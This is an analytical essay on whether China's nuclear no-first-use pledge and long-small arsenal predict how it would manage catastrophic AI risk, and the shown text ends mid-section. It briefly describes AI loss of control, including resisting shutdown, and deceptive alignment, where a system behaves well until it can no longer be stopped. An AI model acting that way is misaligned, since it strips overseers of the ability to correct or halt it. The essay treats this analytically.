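# China's nuclear restraint as a guide to how it would handle catastrophic AI risk

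## China's nuclear policy and the inference to AI

China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 at the Lop Nor test site in Xinjiang. That day its government promised never to use nuclear weapons first. For about the next half century, China kept a small arsenal and stored the warheads apart from the missiles. Scholars of nuclear strategy commonly describe this record as one of restraint.

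China is also trying to build advanced AI, meaning systems at or beyond the present frontier whose failure or misuse could do catastrophic harm. No government has much experience handling such systems. China's nuclear record is a natural precedent to consider because it covers sixty years of decisions about a technology that could kill millions. Specialists disagree about why the arsenal stayed small, and whether the record is a good guide to AI depends largely on the reason.

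### The declaration of 16 October 1964

In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), the Chinese government announced the test and said it had built the bomb to defend itself against American "nuclear blackmail" and to break the monopoly of the existing nuclear powers. China's concern about American nuclear threats went back to the Korean War. Niu (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security*, traces China's January 1955 decision to develop a nuclear industry to President Truman's statement in November 1950 that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons against Chinese soldiers in Korea, the Eisenhower administration's threat in May 1953 to use them to end the war, and Mao Zedong's distrust of a Soviet offer of nuclear protection.

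In the statement's best-known sentence, China pledges never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, at any time or "under any circumstances". This policy, known as no first use, has no exceptions as worded, so it rules out a nuclear reply even to a conventional invasion. China and India are the only nuclear-armed states that have declared a no-first-use policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances* (2025). Mount (2024), in *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, calls China's declared policy the most restrictive of any nuclear-armed nation, but reports that American officials put little trust in it.

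The rest of the document is more combative than the pledge. The government called the 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests, signed by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, "a big fraud". It repeated Mao's saying that the atom bomb is a paper tiger and said that people, not weapons, decide wars. It also argued that nuclear weapons were more likely to be abolished once the nuclear powers' opponents had them too.

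China's 1964 statement did not contain a second promise, never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none, although many accounts say it did. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015), for instance, dates both promises to the day of the test. In the statement, the government proposed a world summit and, as a first step, an agreement by all present and soon-to-be nuclear powers not to use the weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or each other. China gave its own assurances to non-nuclear states later, at the United Nations in 1978 and 1995, according to the Arms Control Association. In its *Statement on security assurances* (1995), the Chinese government undertook not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against such states "at any time or under any circumstances". The United States, Russia, Britain and France also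 gave assurances that year, but each kept an exception for a non-nuclear state that attacks it in association with a nuclear-armed one.

### The vocabulary of deterrence, with one example

Suppose a country owns 200 nuclear warheads, and its enemy's best surprise attack would destroy all but ten of them. Most of the terms strategists use about China describe different ways of thinking about the size of the arsenal and the number of warheads that would survive.

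Minimal deterrence means keeping only the nuclear force thought necessary to deter attack. If the prospect of ten nuclear explosions would deter an enemy, and 200 warheads are enough to make that threat credible, the country has no use for more, even if the enemy has 5,000. China's State Council Information Office uses similar language in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), which refers to keeping nuclear capabilities "at the minimum level required for national security".

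Assured retaliation is a strategy that relies on enough weapons surviving a first strike to hit back, without matching the enemy's numbers. If one warhead in twenty would survive a first strike, a country that wants ten to reach their targets in retaliation needs an arsenal of 200. If the enemy then builds missile defences that can stop half of the incoming warheads, the country needs twenty survivors. It can expand its arsenal to 400, or keep 200 and hide them better so that one in ten survives. A government can therefore double its arsenal without changing its strategy, and an outsider who only counts warheads can't tell whether the strategy has changed. Cunningham and Fravel relied on this distinction between arsenal size and strategy in 2015, when they predicted that China would keep assured retaliation and also add missiles and warheads able to reach the United States.

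Fravel and Medeiros argued in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010) that "assured retaliation" describes China's nuclear policy better than the more usual "minimum deterrence". They say Mao and Deng Xiaoping both believed a small number of survivable weapons would be enough, but left "survivable" and "enough" undefined for decades.

China may have settled for less than assured retaliation. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang of Renmin University in Beijing argues that China's deterrent relies on "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker cannot be confident of destroying every warhead. If the force in the example had 20 warheads instead of 200, each with the same independent one-in-twenty chance of survival, one would survive on average. The chance that none survived would be 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, so an attacker would face a roughly 64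 per cent chance that China could fire back at least one. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu modelled nuclear exchanges with the Soviet Union in 1984 and with the United States in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all of them.

Counterforce, the attacker's side of the same calculation, means weapons and plans for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. In the American strategy against China that Glaser and Fetter (2016) describe, the United States would attack Chinese nuclear forces on land and at sea, along with the command systems China needs to launch them. It would then use missile defences against whatever China still managed to fire. In the example, the attacker would try to raise the number destroyed from 190 to as close to 200 as possible and use interceptors against the rest.

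The last term is launch on warning, which Chinese texts call early-warning counterstrike. The country detects an incoming strike by satellite or radar and fires back before it lands. It can then send every warhead that is ready to go, up to all 200, instead of the ten it would otherwise have had. But its leaders must decide within minutes, and a false alarm could start a nuclear war, a danger that Niu also lists. Specialists disagree about whether the practice is compatible with no first use. Cunningham and Fravel class it as a first-use posture, whereas *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) finds that China is probably adopting it and still appears to keep its pledge.

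### The classic posture

Reliable figures for the early arsenal are scarce. Fravel and Medeiros collected estimates that China had about 75 warheads and tens of aircraft bombs ten years after its first test, and perhaps 151 warheads in 1985, roughly half of what Britain and France had at the time. China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, less than 3 per cent of the American and Soviet total. It had enough fissile material to build a larger force but did not.

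The weapons were also hard to use quickly. China had no missile that could reach Washington or Moscow until the early 1980s, reportedly only four by the early 1990s, and about twenty later that decade. These missiles stood in fixed silos, and fuelling them was slow and dangerous. Crews kept most of the shorter-range missiles in caves and had to roll them out, raise them and fuel them before launch. China's only missile submarine at the time made no deterrent patrols before its refit in the mid-1990s, and the country had no system to warn of incoming missiles. Fravel and Medeiros call the degree of vulnerability that China accepted "striking".

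According to Mount, each Chinese missile base for decades kept its operational warheads at a central site. Before a strike, regiments would have had to distribute the warheads to launch units, which would then have fitted them to the missiles. A country that stores warheads this way can have a sizeable stockpile (every warhead available for military use) but hardly any deployed warheads (those on missiles or at bomber bases). It also cannot launch on warning. Mount regards the practice as a costly signal, an act that shows intent because a state with other intentions would be unwilling to accept its drawbacks. A government that planned to strike first would be unlikely to choose an arrangement that slowed its own forces and made them easier to destroy.

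China's military doctrine matched its hardware. Chinese military texts describe only one campaign for the nuclear forces, the "nuclear counterstrike campaign", which begins after an enemy has attacked China with nuclear weapons. Cunningham and Fravel found only this campaign in the 1987, 2001 and 2013 editions of the army's main strategy text.

Much of this has since changed. China introduced its first road-mobile, solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles in the mid-2000s. The US Defense Department's estimate of China's stockpile, which Cheng cites, rose from 200 warheads in 2020 to 600 in 2024.

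### The catastrophic risks of AI

Talk of "AI risk" covers several dangers, and a government could be careful about one and careless about another. Four matter here.

One of the four dangers is deliberate misuse by a state. A government might direct an AI system to disable another country's power grid or help design a pathogen. This is the closest counterpart to the first use of a nuclear weapon, and the only one of the four to which something like the 1964 pledge would apply directly.

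AI could also cause harm by accident, without anyone intending it. A military system for identifying threats might misclassify an exercise as an attack, or software that manages critical infrastructure might fail in conditions its developers never tested. Nuclear forces also have accidents. The State Council Information Office says that China's safety rules and highly centralised command prevent any accidental or unauthorised launch of its missiles.

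Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. Nuclear weapons are only a weak parallel. A warhead can go off by mistake, and an officer can disobey orders, but a warhead cannot pursue a course of action or resist being switched off.

Finally, dangerous AI systems can spread through sale, theft or publication. The nuclear equivalent is proliferation, but a bomb requires fissile material, while a copy of an AI model requires only a file and computers to run it on. The most extreme case is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published. Anyone can then run or alter it, and the release cannot be undone.

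### From warheads to AI in three steps

Few authors argue the whole way from nuclear weapons to AI. Fravel and Medeiros wrote about warheads and doctrine, and anyone who draws a forecast about AI from their work is extending it. The extension has three steps:

1. China behaved with restraint in nuclear matters.
2. The behaviour shows a lasting disposition or a stable rule.
3. That disposition or rule carries over to AI.

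The inference starts from the historical claim that China has shown nuclear restraint, which has wide support for the decades before 2019. RAND (2017), for example, described China's limited arsenal and restrained posture as an outlier among nuclear powers. The claim describes only China's conduct and does not explain the motive behind it.

Motive matters at the second step, where most of the disagreement lies. A disposition here is a settled attitude, such as a belief that weapons of mass destruction are of little use for winning wars. Under a rule, China acts in a particular way in a particular kind of circumstance, so its behavior changes when the circumstances do. The same decades of restraint can fit more than one such account. Fravel and Medeiros offered two explanations for the slow growth of the arsenal. One was the beliefs of Mao and Deng, and the other was that the army, disrupted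 by the Cultural Revolution, had been unable to develop a nuclear strategy.

The third step infers how China would handle AI from how it has handled nuclear weapons. This step can fail even if the other two hold, because a country that is cautious with one technology may still take risks with another.

Four views of what the record predicts differ in which of these steps they take.

| View | Restraint in conduct | Lasting disposition or rule | Carries over to AI | Forecast |
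|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is a settled habit | Accepts | Accepts: a disposition to caution | Accepts | Caution |
| Restraint reflected weakness | Accepts | Denies the disposition; accepts a rule of strategic opportunism | Accepts | Limits while China is behind, fewer once it has an advantage |
| Restraint depends on the main adversary | Accepts | Accepts a conditional rule: do what the chief rival's forces make necessary | Accepts | Conduct that follows what the United States does |
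| The record says little about AI | Can accept | Can accept | Denies | None from this source |

Strategic opportunism, in the second row, means accepting limits while weak or while they bind rivals more, and dropping them when doing so brings an advantage. People who hold this view agree that the arsenal was small and the warheads were in storage, but they deny that a small arsenal is evidence of a cautious government, and they expect China to make the same calculation about AI. In the adversary view, restraint is also conditional, but it depends on a rival's behaviour. A rich and strong China would still hold back as long as the United States did not threaten its ability to retaliate.

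Critics can reject the inference from China's nuclear policy to AI without settling why the arsenal stayed small. Whether the cause was Mao's ideas, poverty, or an American threat that China found tolerable, they can argue that it doesn't show how China would treat AI, a technology that companies build, that makes money, and that may endanger its makers.

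## The case that restraint is a settled habit and predicts caution

If China kept its arsenal small because its leaders thought a large one pointless, its restraint came from conviction and might outlast the conditions of the Cold War. Fravel and Medeiros make the fullest case for this explanation. Earlier scholars had often inferred the leaders' beliefs from the arsenal itself. Jeffrey Lewis, for instance, argued in 2007 that Chinese leaders thought deterrence was easy to achieve, citing how few warheads they had built. That reasoning is circular if the aim is to explain why they built so few. Fravel and Medeiros instead collected the leaders' own words from memoirs, official chronologies and volumes of selected works.

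### What the leaders thought nuclear weapons were for

In these writings, the main uses of nuclear weapons are to deter a nuclear attack and to resist blackmail by countries that have the bomb. Fravel and Medeiros found no senior leader who saw them as a means of winning a war. Mao concluded after Hiroshima and Nagasaki that atomic bombs alone could not have forced Japan to surrender. Marshal Ye Jianying said in 1961 that the weapons were hard to use on a battlefield because of terrain, climate and the course of the fighting. By the mid-1970s Deng thought that the two superpowers had so many bombs that neither would find it easy to fire first, and that the next world war might well be conventional.

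The leaders also believed that a few weapons were enough for deterrence, though they were vague about the number. Mao wanted "a few", and in 1978, while China was developing its first intercontinental missile, Deng set the guideline "few but capable". Deng told Chile's foreign minister the same year that China would stop developing the weapons once it had the power to counterattack. In 1981 General Zhang Aiping, who became defence minister the next year, said the weapons programme's task was to build missiles that would survive a surprise attack and to shorten the time needed to launch them, not to compare numbers with the enemy. He said precision could come later.

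Together the two beliefs keep an arsenal small, because a country that does not plan to win a nuclear war has little reason to add warheads whenever its enemy adds missiles. Chinese military texts did list enemy forces among the targets for retaliation, but according to Fravel and Medeiros, such strikes were meant mainly to shock the enemy into ending the war.

Chinese officials even disliked the word "deterrence". The usual Chinese translation, *weishe*, suggests using overwhelming force to intimidate someone into submission, which they saw as something the superpowers did to China. After an internal debate in the 1980s, they accepted using the word in private, but China continued to oppose "nuclear deterrence" publicly until 1996.

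Deng made several of these statements to visiting foreign leaders, with whom he had reason to sound moderate, and party publishers chose what to print. The 1978 guideline and Zhang's remarks are better evidence because they concerned China's own weapons programme. In 1981 Deng said that China would have more weapons if its rivals had more. That remark fits a different explanation, in which the size of the arsenal depends on the adversary.

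### Whether China was simply too poor

Fravel and Medeiros accept that shortages may have kept China's arsenal small in the early years, whatever its leaders believed, but they doubt that shortages explain why it stayed small. Official defence spending took between 14 and 26 per cent of the government's budget from 1967 to 1982. They argue that China could have used that money to mass-produce the DF-3 and DF-4, two missiles of less than intercontinental range that it had already developed and deployed, but it added them slowly. According to its own government, China had also developed a neutron bomb by the mid-1980s. It never deployed this low-yield nuclear weapon, which would have been useful against columns of Soviet tanks.

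The 1990s are a better test, because by then China had money and its army had recovered from the Cultural Revolution. The army rewrote its doctrine for conventional war almost completely. It had a few hundred short- and medium-range conventional missiles in the mid-to-late 1990s and perhaps 1,500 ballistic and cruise missiles by about 2010. The nuclear force barely grew by comparison, and estimates for 2009 range from 121 to 160 deployed warheads. Chinese strategists had also debated "limited deterrence", a doctrine that requires the ability to fight a nuclear war at every level of escalation, but China did not adopt it. Poverty can't explain why China expanded its conventional missile force so much faster than its nuclear one. Its main military concern at the time, a war over Taiwan, might explain part of the difference.

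The belief explanation has since led to a bad forecast. In 2010 Fravel and Medeiros saw "little evidence" that China planned to go above 500 warheads. The Belfer Center's *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation*, a summary of Cunningham and Fravel's 2015 article, judged China "unlikely to dramatically increase" its force and predicted only a modest expansion. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads reached 600 in 2024. Supporters can answer that China's leaders kept their belief but changed their estimate of how many warheads would be enough. But if the same belief is consistent with both 150 warheads and 600, it is of limited use for predicting what China will build.

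### A belief held at the top

The beliefs of two politicians lasted for decades partly because of who was allowed to make nuclear strategy. In *Shifts in Warfare and Party Unity*, Fravel (2018) argues that China made major changes to its conventional strategy only when the way wars are fought had changed and the party leadership was united enough to let senior officers respond. His book *Active Defense* (2019) argues that the top party leaders never handed nuclear strategy over to the generals, so officers had no authority to rewrite it when warfare changed, as they could with plans for a land war.

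In Fravel and Medeiros's account, Mao and Deng supplied a general idea, and weapons scientists interpreted it and turned it into plans for particular warheads and missiles. The army's operational staff had little part in either step. The Second Artillery, as the missile force was then called, looked after the weapons as a technical branch. It opened its first research office at headquarters in 1978 and produced its first systematic study of nuclear operations in the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the first test. Secrecy also limited discussion, and many Second Artillery officers could not tell even their families what they worked on.

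This arrangement removed a source of pressure for more weapons. American and Soviet planners wrote detailed doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, and such doctrines create requirements for weapons. In China, the people most likely to write one had little say. Fravel and Medeiros cite the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston's work on the "limited deterrence" debate as a sign that the strategy might have changed if the army, and especially the missile force, had been more influential. Restraint therefore depended on the beliefs of a few leaders whom nobody below them could overrule, and it did not require the army or the nation to be cautious.

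The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, also gives weight to the army's position as the armed wing of the Communist Party, alongside foreign threats, technological limits and the defensive outlook of China's early nuclear strategists. On this account, the leaders' beliefs were one cause among several. That is probably right, but it makes the effect of those beliefs harder to measure separately.

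Control from the top also makes the habit easier to break, because if one leader's conviction can keep the nuclear programme small, a successor who disagrees can expand it. Fravel and Medeiros expected in 2010 that the growing number of officials and experts with a say in nuclear policy would make a rapid change harder. The build-up since then suggests that they were not much of an obstacle.

### The Chinese government's account

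China's government also presents its restraint as a lasting trait. Its State Council Information Office, in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, traces the country's policies to a "cultural tradition of harmony", its socialist nature and its commitment to peaceful development. The office says China has always exercised "the utmost restraint" in the scale and development of its nuclear weapons. *China has minimal nuclear arsenal, seeks no arms race with US*, Zhuang's article in the *South China Morning Post*, gives the phrase as "extreme restraint".

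The Information Office supports the claim by saying that China has never threatened another country with nuclear weapons, stationed them abroad or offered an ally a nuclear umbrella, meaning a promise to defend it with them. It adds that China has closed nuclear weapons plants in Chongqing and Qinghai. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) reports that Major General Yao Yunzhu of the army's Academy of Military Science gave much the same description years earlier, of a minimum arsenal kept only for retaliation, with no umbrella for other countries. Some of these points are substantial, because the United States has kept nuclear weapons in allied countries for decades and China could have sought similar arrangements.

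China's promise to avoid arms races leaves room for a large build-up. The Information Office says China will never engage in one with any country in expenditure, quantity or scale. But a country with 600 warheads can triple its force and still say it is not competing in numbers with a country that has several thousand. The phrase "the minimum level required for national security" gives no number either. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) finds little in the Information Office's document to explain a build-up that American intelligence expects to reach roughly 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

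Outsiders can't easily check whether China's restraint is a settled habit, and Chinese policy keeps it that way. The Information Office says that openness about intentions and policies matters most in practice, and that the no-first-use pledge is itself the most practical form of transparency. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) warns that the white paper, the first of its kind in twenty years, may disappoint readers who hoped for details about the arsenal. The white paper doesn't settle whether the habit persists, because a government that had given up restraint but wanted to keep its reputation for it could also have written it.

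China's 2025 arms control white paper does at least put nuclear weapons and AI under one policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* notes that the 1995 edition discussed troop cuts and low defence spending at length, while the 2025 edition adds a chapter on emerging fields, including AI.

### From the pledge to advanced AI

The blogger Arjun Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, extends the argument to AI, citing the no-first-use pledge as part of his evidence. He is answering American politicians, investors and AI executives who say that the United States must win the AI race because a victorious China would be dangerous. He finds three fears in what they say: that China might overthrow Western governments, that it might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system, or that it might use AI to make its own regime impossible to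 overthrow. He argues only against the first.

He calls China "not an aggressive nation at all" and points out that no other nuclear power has made such an unconditional pledge. The rest of his evidence comes from foreign policy. China has one overseas military base, in Djibouti, and one mutual-defence treaty, with North Korea, while the United States has more than 700 bases and a large network of allies. China spends 1.7 per cent of its national income on its military; the United States spends 3.4 per cent. China has settled most of its border disputes in central and southeast Asia peacefully, often taking the smaller share of the land, and has almost no history of sponsoring coups. To explain this, he cites Henry Kissinger, who wrote that Americans feel obliged to spread their values while China does not try to convert anyone.

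Panickssery argues from China's disposition. In this view, China has not tried to run other countries because of how its leaders see the world, so a China with advanced AI would not try to either. The argument depends little on the pledge, so someone who thought the pledge worthless could still accept most of it.

### Objections to the argument

Panickssery writes that, as far as he can tell, China has never attacked a country that does not border it. Among other objections, readers of the post pointed out that a Chinese fleet under the admiral Zheng He fought the kingdom of Kotte in Sri Lanka in the early fifteenth century. A single expedition six hundred years ago hardly matters for AI. The larger problem is that a country whose army could not cross an ocean would fight its wars near home whether it was peaceful or not, and since 1949 Chinese forces have fought in Korea (1950–53), against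 India (1962), on the Soviet border (1969) and in Vietnam (1979). Defenders can fairly reply that the last of these wars was in 1979 and that China's reach has grown enormously since. Others suspect, in line with the opportunist view, that China is only hiding its strength.

Taiwan is a harder objection to answer, and Panickssery's essay does not mention it. The Chinese government regards the island as part of China and its separation as an unresolved result of the civil war, so it would see an invasion as consistent with a tradition of leaving foreign countries alone. An invasion would also be weak evidence about whether China wants to topple the American government, which is the fear Panickssery set out to answer. But his forecast is narrow, because the habit covers only what Chinese leaders count as foreign. That excludes Taiwan, which makes many of the chips that advanced AI depends on.

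Other critics think national character is the wrong thing to study. They argue that great powers pursue their interests, and that anyone who predicted American foreign policy from the country's democratic ideals would often have been wrong. China also became rich and powerful through trade in peacetime, so its conduct since 1979 doesn't show whether its government is peaceable or calculating.

The nuclear record supports Panickssery's argument more than he seems to notice. Fravel and Medeiros wrote their article partly because theories based on interests could not easily explain China's nuclear policy. A state that puts survival first and faces two hostile superpowers should want a reliable deterrent, yet China accepted a weak one for decades although it had the material for a stronger one. Its leaders pursued security, but their beliefs about the bomb determined what they thought security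 required.

The most direct objection, which Panickssery concedes, is that countries may become aggressive once they are rich and strong, however passive they were before. He compares China with the United States of 1895, which had a tiny army and was about to become a world power. A commenter on his essay goes further, arguing that if China alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and could take over the world easily and almost without risk, "obviously they would do so". The United States is a partial counterexample because it alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to defeat the Soviet Union, though doing so would have been neither easy nor safe. No state has ever faced the choice the commenter describes, so China's past conduct can't settle what it would do.

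Even if Panickssery is right about aggression, his argument applies only to deliberate misuse by a state. It doesn't cover accidents, loss of control or the spread of dangerous models, because a state can habitually refrain from attacking others without being careful with technology.

### Mao's and Deng's beliefs, and Xi's

The inference is weakest when applied to Xi Jinping, because it rests mainly on the views of Mao, who died in 1976, and Deng, who died in 1997. Fravel and Medeiros found similar views in Jiang Zemin's speeches and in senior officers' writings from the Hu Jintao period. But their article appeared two years before Xi took over, and the rapid growth of the arsenal has happened under him.

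Outsiders also cannot learn the leaders' views simply by asking Chinese specialists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that many of China's nuclear experts accept the Western idea of "strategic stability", in which each side is safer because both are vulnerable. Political leaders have never accepted this idea, and use the phrase to mean the general health of a relationship between two countries. If the leaders set strategy, their meaning is the one that counts. The same caution applies to AI, because the Politburo may or may not share a Chinese scientist's worries about loss of control.

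The old belief that a small arsenal is enough also fits AI badly. A few surviving warheads can deter an enemy because they are just as destructive however many warheads the enemy has. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that this logic fails for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The first country to get AGI would gain so much that each side has a reason to launch an unsafe system before the other does. This conclusion holds only if the winner's advantage would be huge and permanent, and nobody knows whether it would be. If the lead were modest or brief, a government could reasonably settle for staying close behind, much as Deng settled for nuclear weapons that were "few but capable".

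It is also hard to call the old restraint caution. Mao and Deng held back because they thought little of the bomb as a weapon of war, and they accepted considerable danger in doing so. Wu cites two American scholars, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued that the United States could have destroyed China's whole force in a first strike. A leader who thought equally little of AI might not race for it but might also neglect its safety, while one who thought it would decide the balance of power might race. To handle AI carefully, a leader would need to believe that it endangers its owner, and the statements about nuclear weapons contain almost no sign of that belief.

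The leaders' insistence on control is more likely to carry over to AI. The army's 1987 strategy text lists centralised control first among its principles for nuclear forces. Fravel and Medeiros suggest that China may have chosen not to deploy its neutron bomb because field commanders would have needed authority to fire it. They do not extend this reasoning to AI, but the extension is plausible, because leaders who would not trust their own officers with a small nuclear weapon have reason to distrust a machine that acts without orders. That would make them wary of losing control of AI, though not slow to build it.

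## The case that restraint reflected weakness and predicts opportunism

Critics of the habit explanation argue that China could not have built a large arsenal for most of the Cold War. If so, keeping a small one involved little sacrifice and reveals little about China's character. Tong Zhao accepts much of this view in *The Bomb is Back* (2026). He rejects the idea that Chinese leaders had special insight into how few weapons a country needs, and attributes the arsenal's history to material limits, imitation of other nuclear powers, pressure from the weapons establishment and the intuitions of individual leaders.

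Zhao's argument concerns nuclear weapons. Extended to AI, it predicts strategic opportunism.

### What China could afford and build

China's leaders spent heavily on the bomb despite the country's poverty. According to Zhao, they kept up lavish funding during the Great Leap Forward, when at least 30 million people starved, and the programme reportedly took more than half of the defence research budget between 1965 and 1979. Even so, China could not come close to matching the superpowers' arsenals. Mao said there was little point in "a beggar competing with a king over treasures". Fravel and Medeiros show that in the mid-1980s the American and Soviet arsenals were more than fifty times the size of China's, so even a doubled Chinese force would have had less than a twenty-fifth as many warheads.

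Deng also spoke of limits in 1975, when he told the officials responsible for ballistic missiles, "We are unable to do too much, but to have it is useful." Fravel and Medeiros quote the remark as evidence of what he thought nuclear weapons were for, but the words "We are unable to do too much" support the constraint explanation.

The Cultural Revolution then damaged the programme from inside. Zhao reports that between 1969 and 1971 the authorities persecuted roughly 80 per cent of the managers at China's nuclear research and production facilities, and about 90 per cent of the senior and mid-level scientists and technicians. Some died, including Wu Jilin, the director of the main base.

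Technology was another limit. The historians John Lewis and Xue Litai, whose work Fravel and Medeiros summarise, argued that what China's engineers could build drove its nuclear modernisation in the 1960s and 1970s, within Mao's general preference for a few good weapons. China's bombers could reach only Japan and the Russian Far East, and their crews trained so little that most would probably have missed their targets. The nuclear forces relied on radio links that a first strike could have disabled. Zhao adds that under Deng the government did not fund the work needed for the DF-5, China's only intercontinental missile, to reach the United States reliably.

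These problems explain the arsenal's poor quality better than its small size. If few warheads would survive an attack, a country has reason to build more, and China had the fissile material to do so. The constraint explanation therefore holds only if China was short of money as well as technology. It is most plausible for the 1960s and 1970s, when the programme was already absorbing so much of the research budget.

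### From weakness to opportunism

Being too weak to build more nuclear weapons would not show that China wanted them, but Zhao offers several reasons to think that at least part of its leadership did. In 1985 Deng instructed that "the military should be patient", which suggests that he was postponing its demands. Since the 1980s the army has shown little resistance to Western ideas such as rapid launch and missile defence, and Zhao interprets its current expansion as something it had long wanted.

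Changes to a Chinese military textbook offer similar evidence. Cheng cites the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, which compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of *Science of Military Strategy*. The later edition drops references to limits on China's nuclear forces, which the institute takes as a sign that economic and political constraints have gone. Cheng also warns that such texts do not necessarily reflect the leaders' views.

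Zhao challenges the view that Mao had unusual insight into the bomb. Stalin also belittled atomic weapons after Hiroshima, and any leader without them had a reason to do so, because it might discourage the United States from exploiting its monopoly. In 1969, after the border clashes with the Soviet Union, Mao led the drafting of an order to prepare for nuclear war. He had earlier been willing to contemplate a war that killed half of humanity if socialism won. According to Zhao, alarm at this recklessness led Khrushchev to stop helping China's weapons programme in 1959. Mao may still have thought a few bombs were enough, but it is hard to see him as generally cautious.

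Deng's record gives less support to the opportunist view. He and like-minded officials stopped work on two types of tactical warhead and shelved a working neutron bomb, because they thought weapons meant for early use would distract from deterrence.

Opportunism also doesn't require a sixty-year plan, only a government whose ambitions grow with its means. Deng did not keep the arsenal small as part of a plan for Xi to complete, and Zhao himself stresses how much the programme has depended on whoever was in charge. Other American analysts find this pattern likely. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Nuclear Posture and Nuclear Posturing* (2024) offers four readings of China's nuclear conduct: strategic calculation, the accumulation of power, the pursuit of status and moralistic posturing. Only the last points even arguably towards restraint. The institute concedes that Chinese secrecy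 rules out complete confidence in any of them.

### Why hidden strength is hard to detect

A commenter on Panickssery's essay raised a more general problem. A state that follows the advice to "hide your strength, bide your time" will behave peacefully while it is weak, whatever it wants in the long run. The commenter compares this to deceptive alignment, the worry in AI safety that a system with harmful aims might behave well until people could no longer stop it. People often attribute the advice to Deng. The commenter thinks the words were his successor's, but that Deng followed a similar policy.

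An observer can learn little about China's aims from restraint it showed while it was weak. Under Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose the observer initially thinks a peaceful China and an opportunist China equally likely. Suppose also that a weak China would show restraint 95 per cent of the time if it were peaceful and 90 per cent of the time if it were opportunist, because a weak state that picks fights is likely to lose them. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 divided by 0.90, or about 1.06, so seeing restraint should raise the observer's probability of peaceful aims from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent.

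Five decades of restraint add little evidence, because a single policy of waiting would explain all of them. If the observer wrongly counted them as five independent pieces of evidence, the probability would reach 57 per cent.

The result changes if the state is strong or gives up a lot by showing restraint. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show the size of the difference.

| Evidence | Probability if peaceful | Probability if opportunist | Belief in peaceful aims, starting at 50% |
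|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap restraint while weak | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Expensive restraint while weak | 95% | 50% | 66% |
| Restraint when strong | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Expansion when strong | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Much of the disagreement about China before the 1990s is over whether it could have built a stronger nuclear deterrent. A weak deterrent is a serious risk even for a state that is only biding its time. If China could have built a stronger one, it gave up security through its restraint, and an observer learns something from that choice. If it could not, restraint required little sacrifice. The argument that China was hiding its strength therefore can't replace the argument that it was constrained, because the first depends on the second.

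The argument also gives no support to the belief that China is hostile. A likelihood ratio close to one should barely change anyone's view, whether they began 90 per cent confident that China's aims were peaceful or only about 10 per cent. The commenter likewise concludes that a state's surface behaviour can't settle how peaceful or warlike it is while it remains weak.

### Leverage without nuclear threats

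Evidence about China's other weapons can better distinguish between the hypotheses. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025), Fiona Cunningham studies how China has tried to pressure the United States without threatening to use nuclear weapons first. Every nuclear-armed state faces the problem of coercing an enemy without setting off a nuclear war. Other countries have threatened nuclear first use or built conventional forces that could win outright. China instead turned to offensive cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and precision conventional missiles, which Cunningham calls "strategic substitution".

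Crises with the United States prompted the change. During the 1995–96 Taiwan crisis, Washington sent aircraft carriers to the area. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing believed the bombing was deliberate. Cunningham describes the response in *CLM Insights Interview with Fiona S. Cunningham*. Jiang Zemin told the army to search urgently for more leverage, and the chief of the general staff, Fu Quanyou, said it had to learn to "win from a position of inferiority". Zhu Guangya, a senior nuclear scientist, doubted that threats of first use would work on an opponent with its own nuclear weapons. Building conventional forces that could defeat the United States would have taken too long, and General Zhang Wannian warned of tight budgets. Cyber, space and missile weapons were quicker to develop than those forces, and threats to use them were more believable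 than nuclear threats because the results would be less catastrophic.

This history supports the opportunist view. While China held back on nuclear weapons, it was looking hard for other ways to threaten a stronger rival. This strategic substitution even relies on nuclear danger, because China dares its enemy to respond by using nuclear weapons first. In *The Logic of Strategic Substitution*, Kania (2025) considers Volt Typhoon an example. The operation reportedly placed malware in critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and Chinese officials later appeared to tell their American counterparts that it was a response to American support for Taiwan.

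Cunningham's account also helps explain why conventional missiles got priority over nuclear ones in the 1990s. Scarcity forced the army to be very selective about what it bought, and leaders chose conventional missiles partly because they believed nuclear threats were of little use. Zhu's scepticism is close to the attitude that Fravel and Medeiros found in Mao and Deng, so weakness does not explain the choice by itself.

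### Whether AI resembles the bomb or its substitutes

Chinese leaders may be content with a small AI capability if they think of AI as they thought of the bomb, but they will probably pursue AI eagerly if they think of it as they thought of cyber weapons. Cunningham does not group AI with cyber weapons, which she classes as substitutes. A substitute must threaten large-scale damage that is hard to defend against, cross an important threshold when used in a limited war, and share technology with nuclear arsenals, so that using it risks nuclear escalation. She says AI does not meet these conditions because it is a general-purpose technology.

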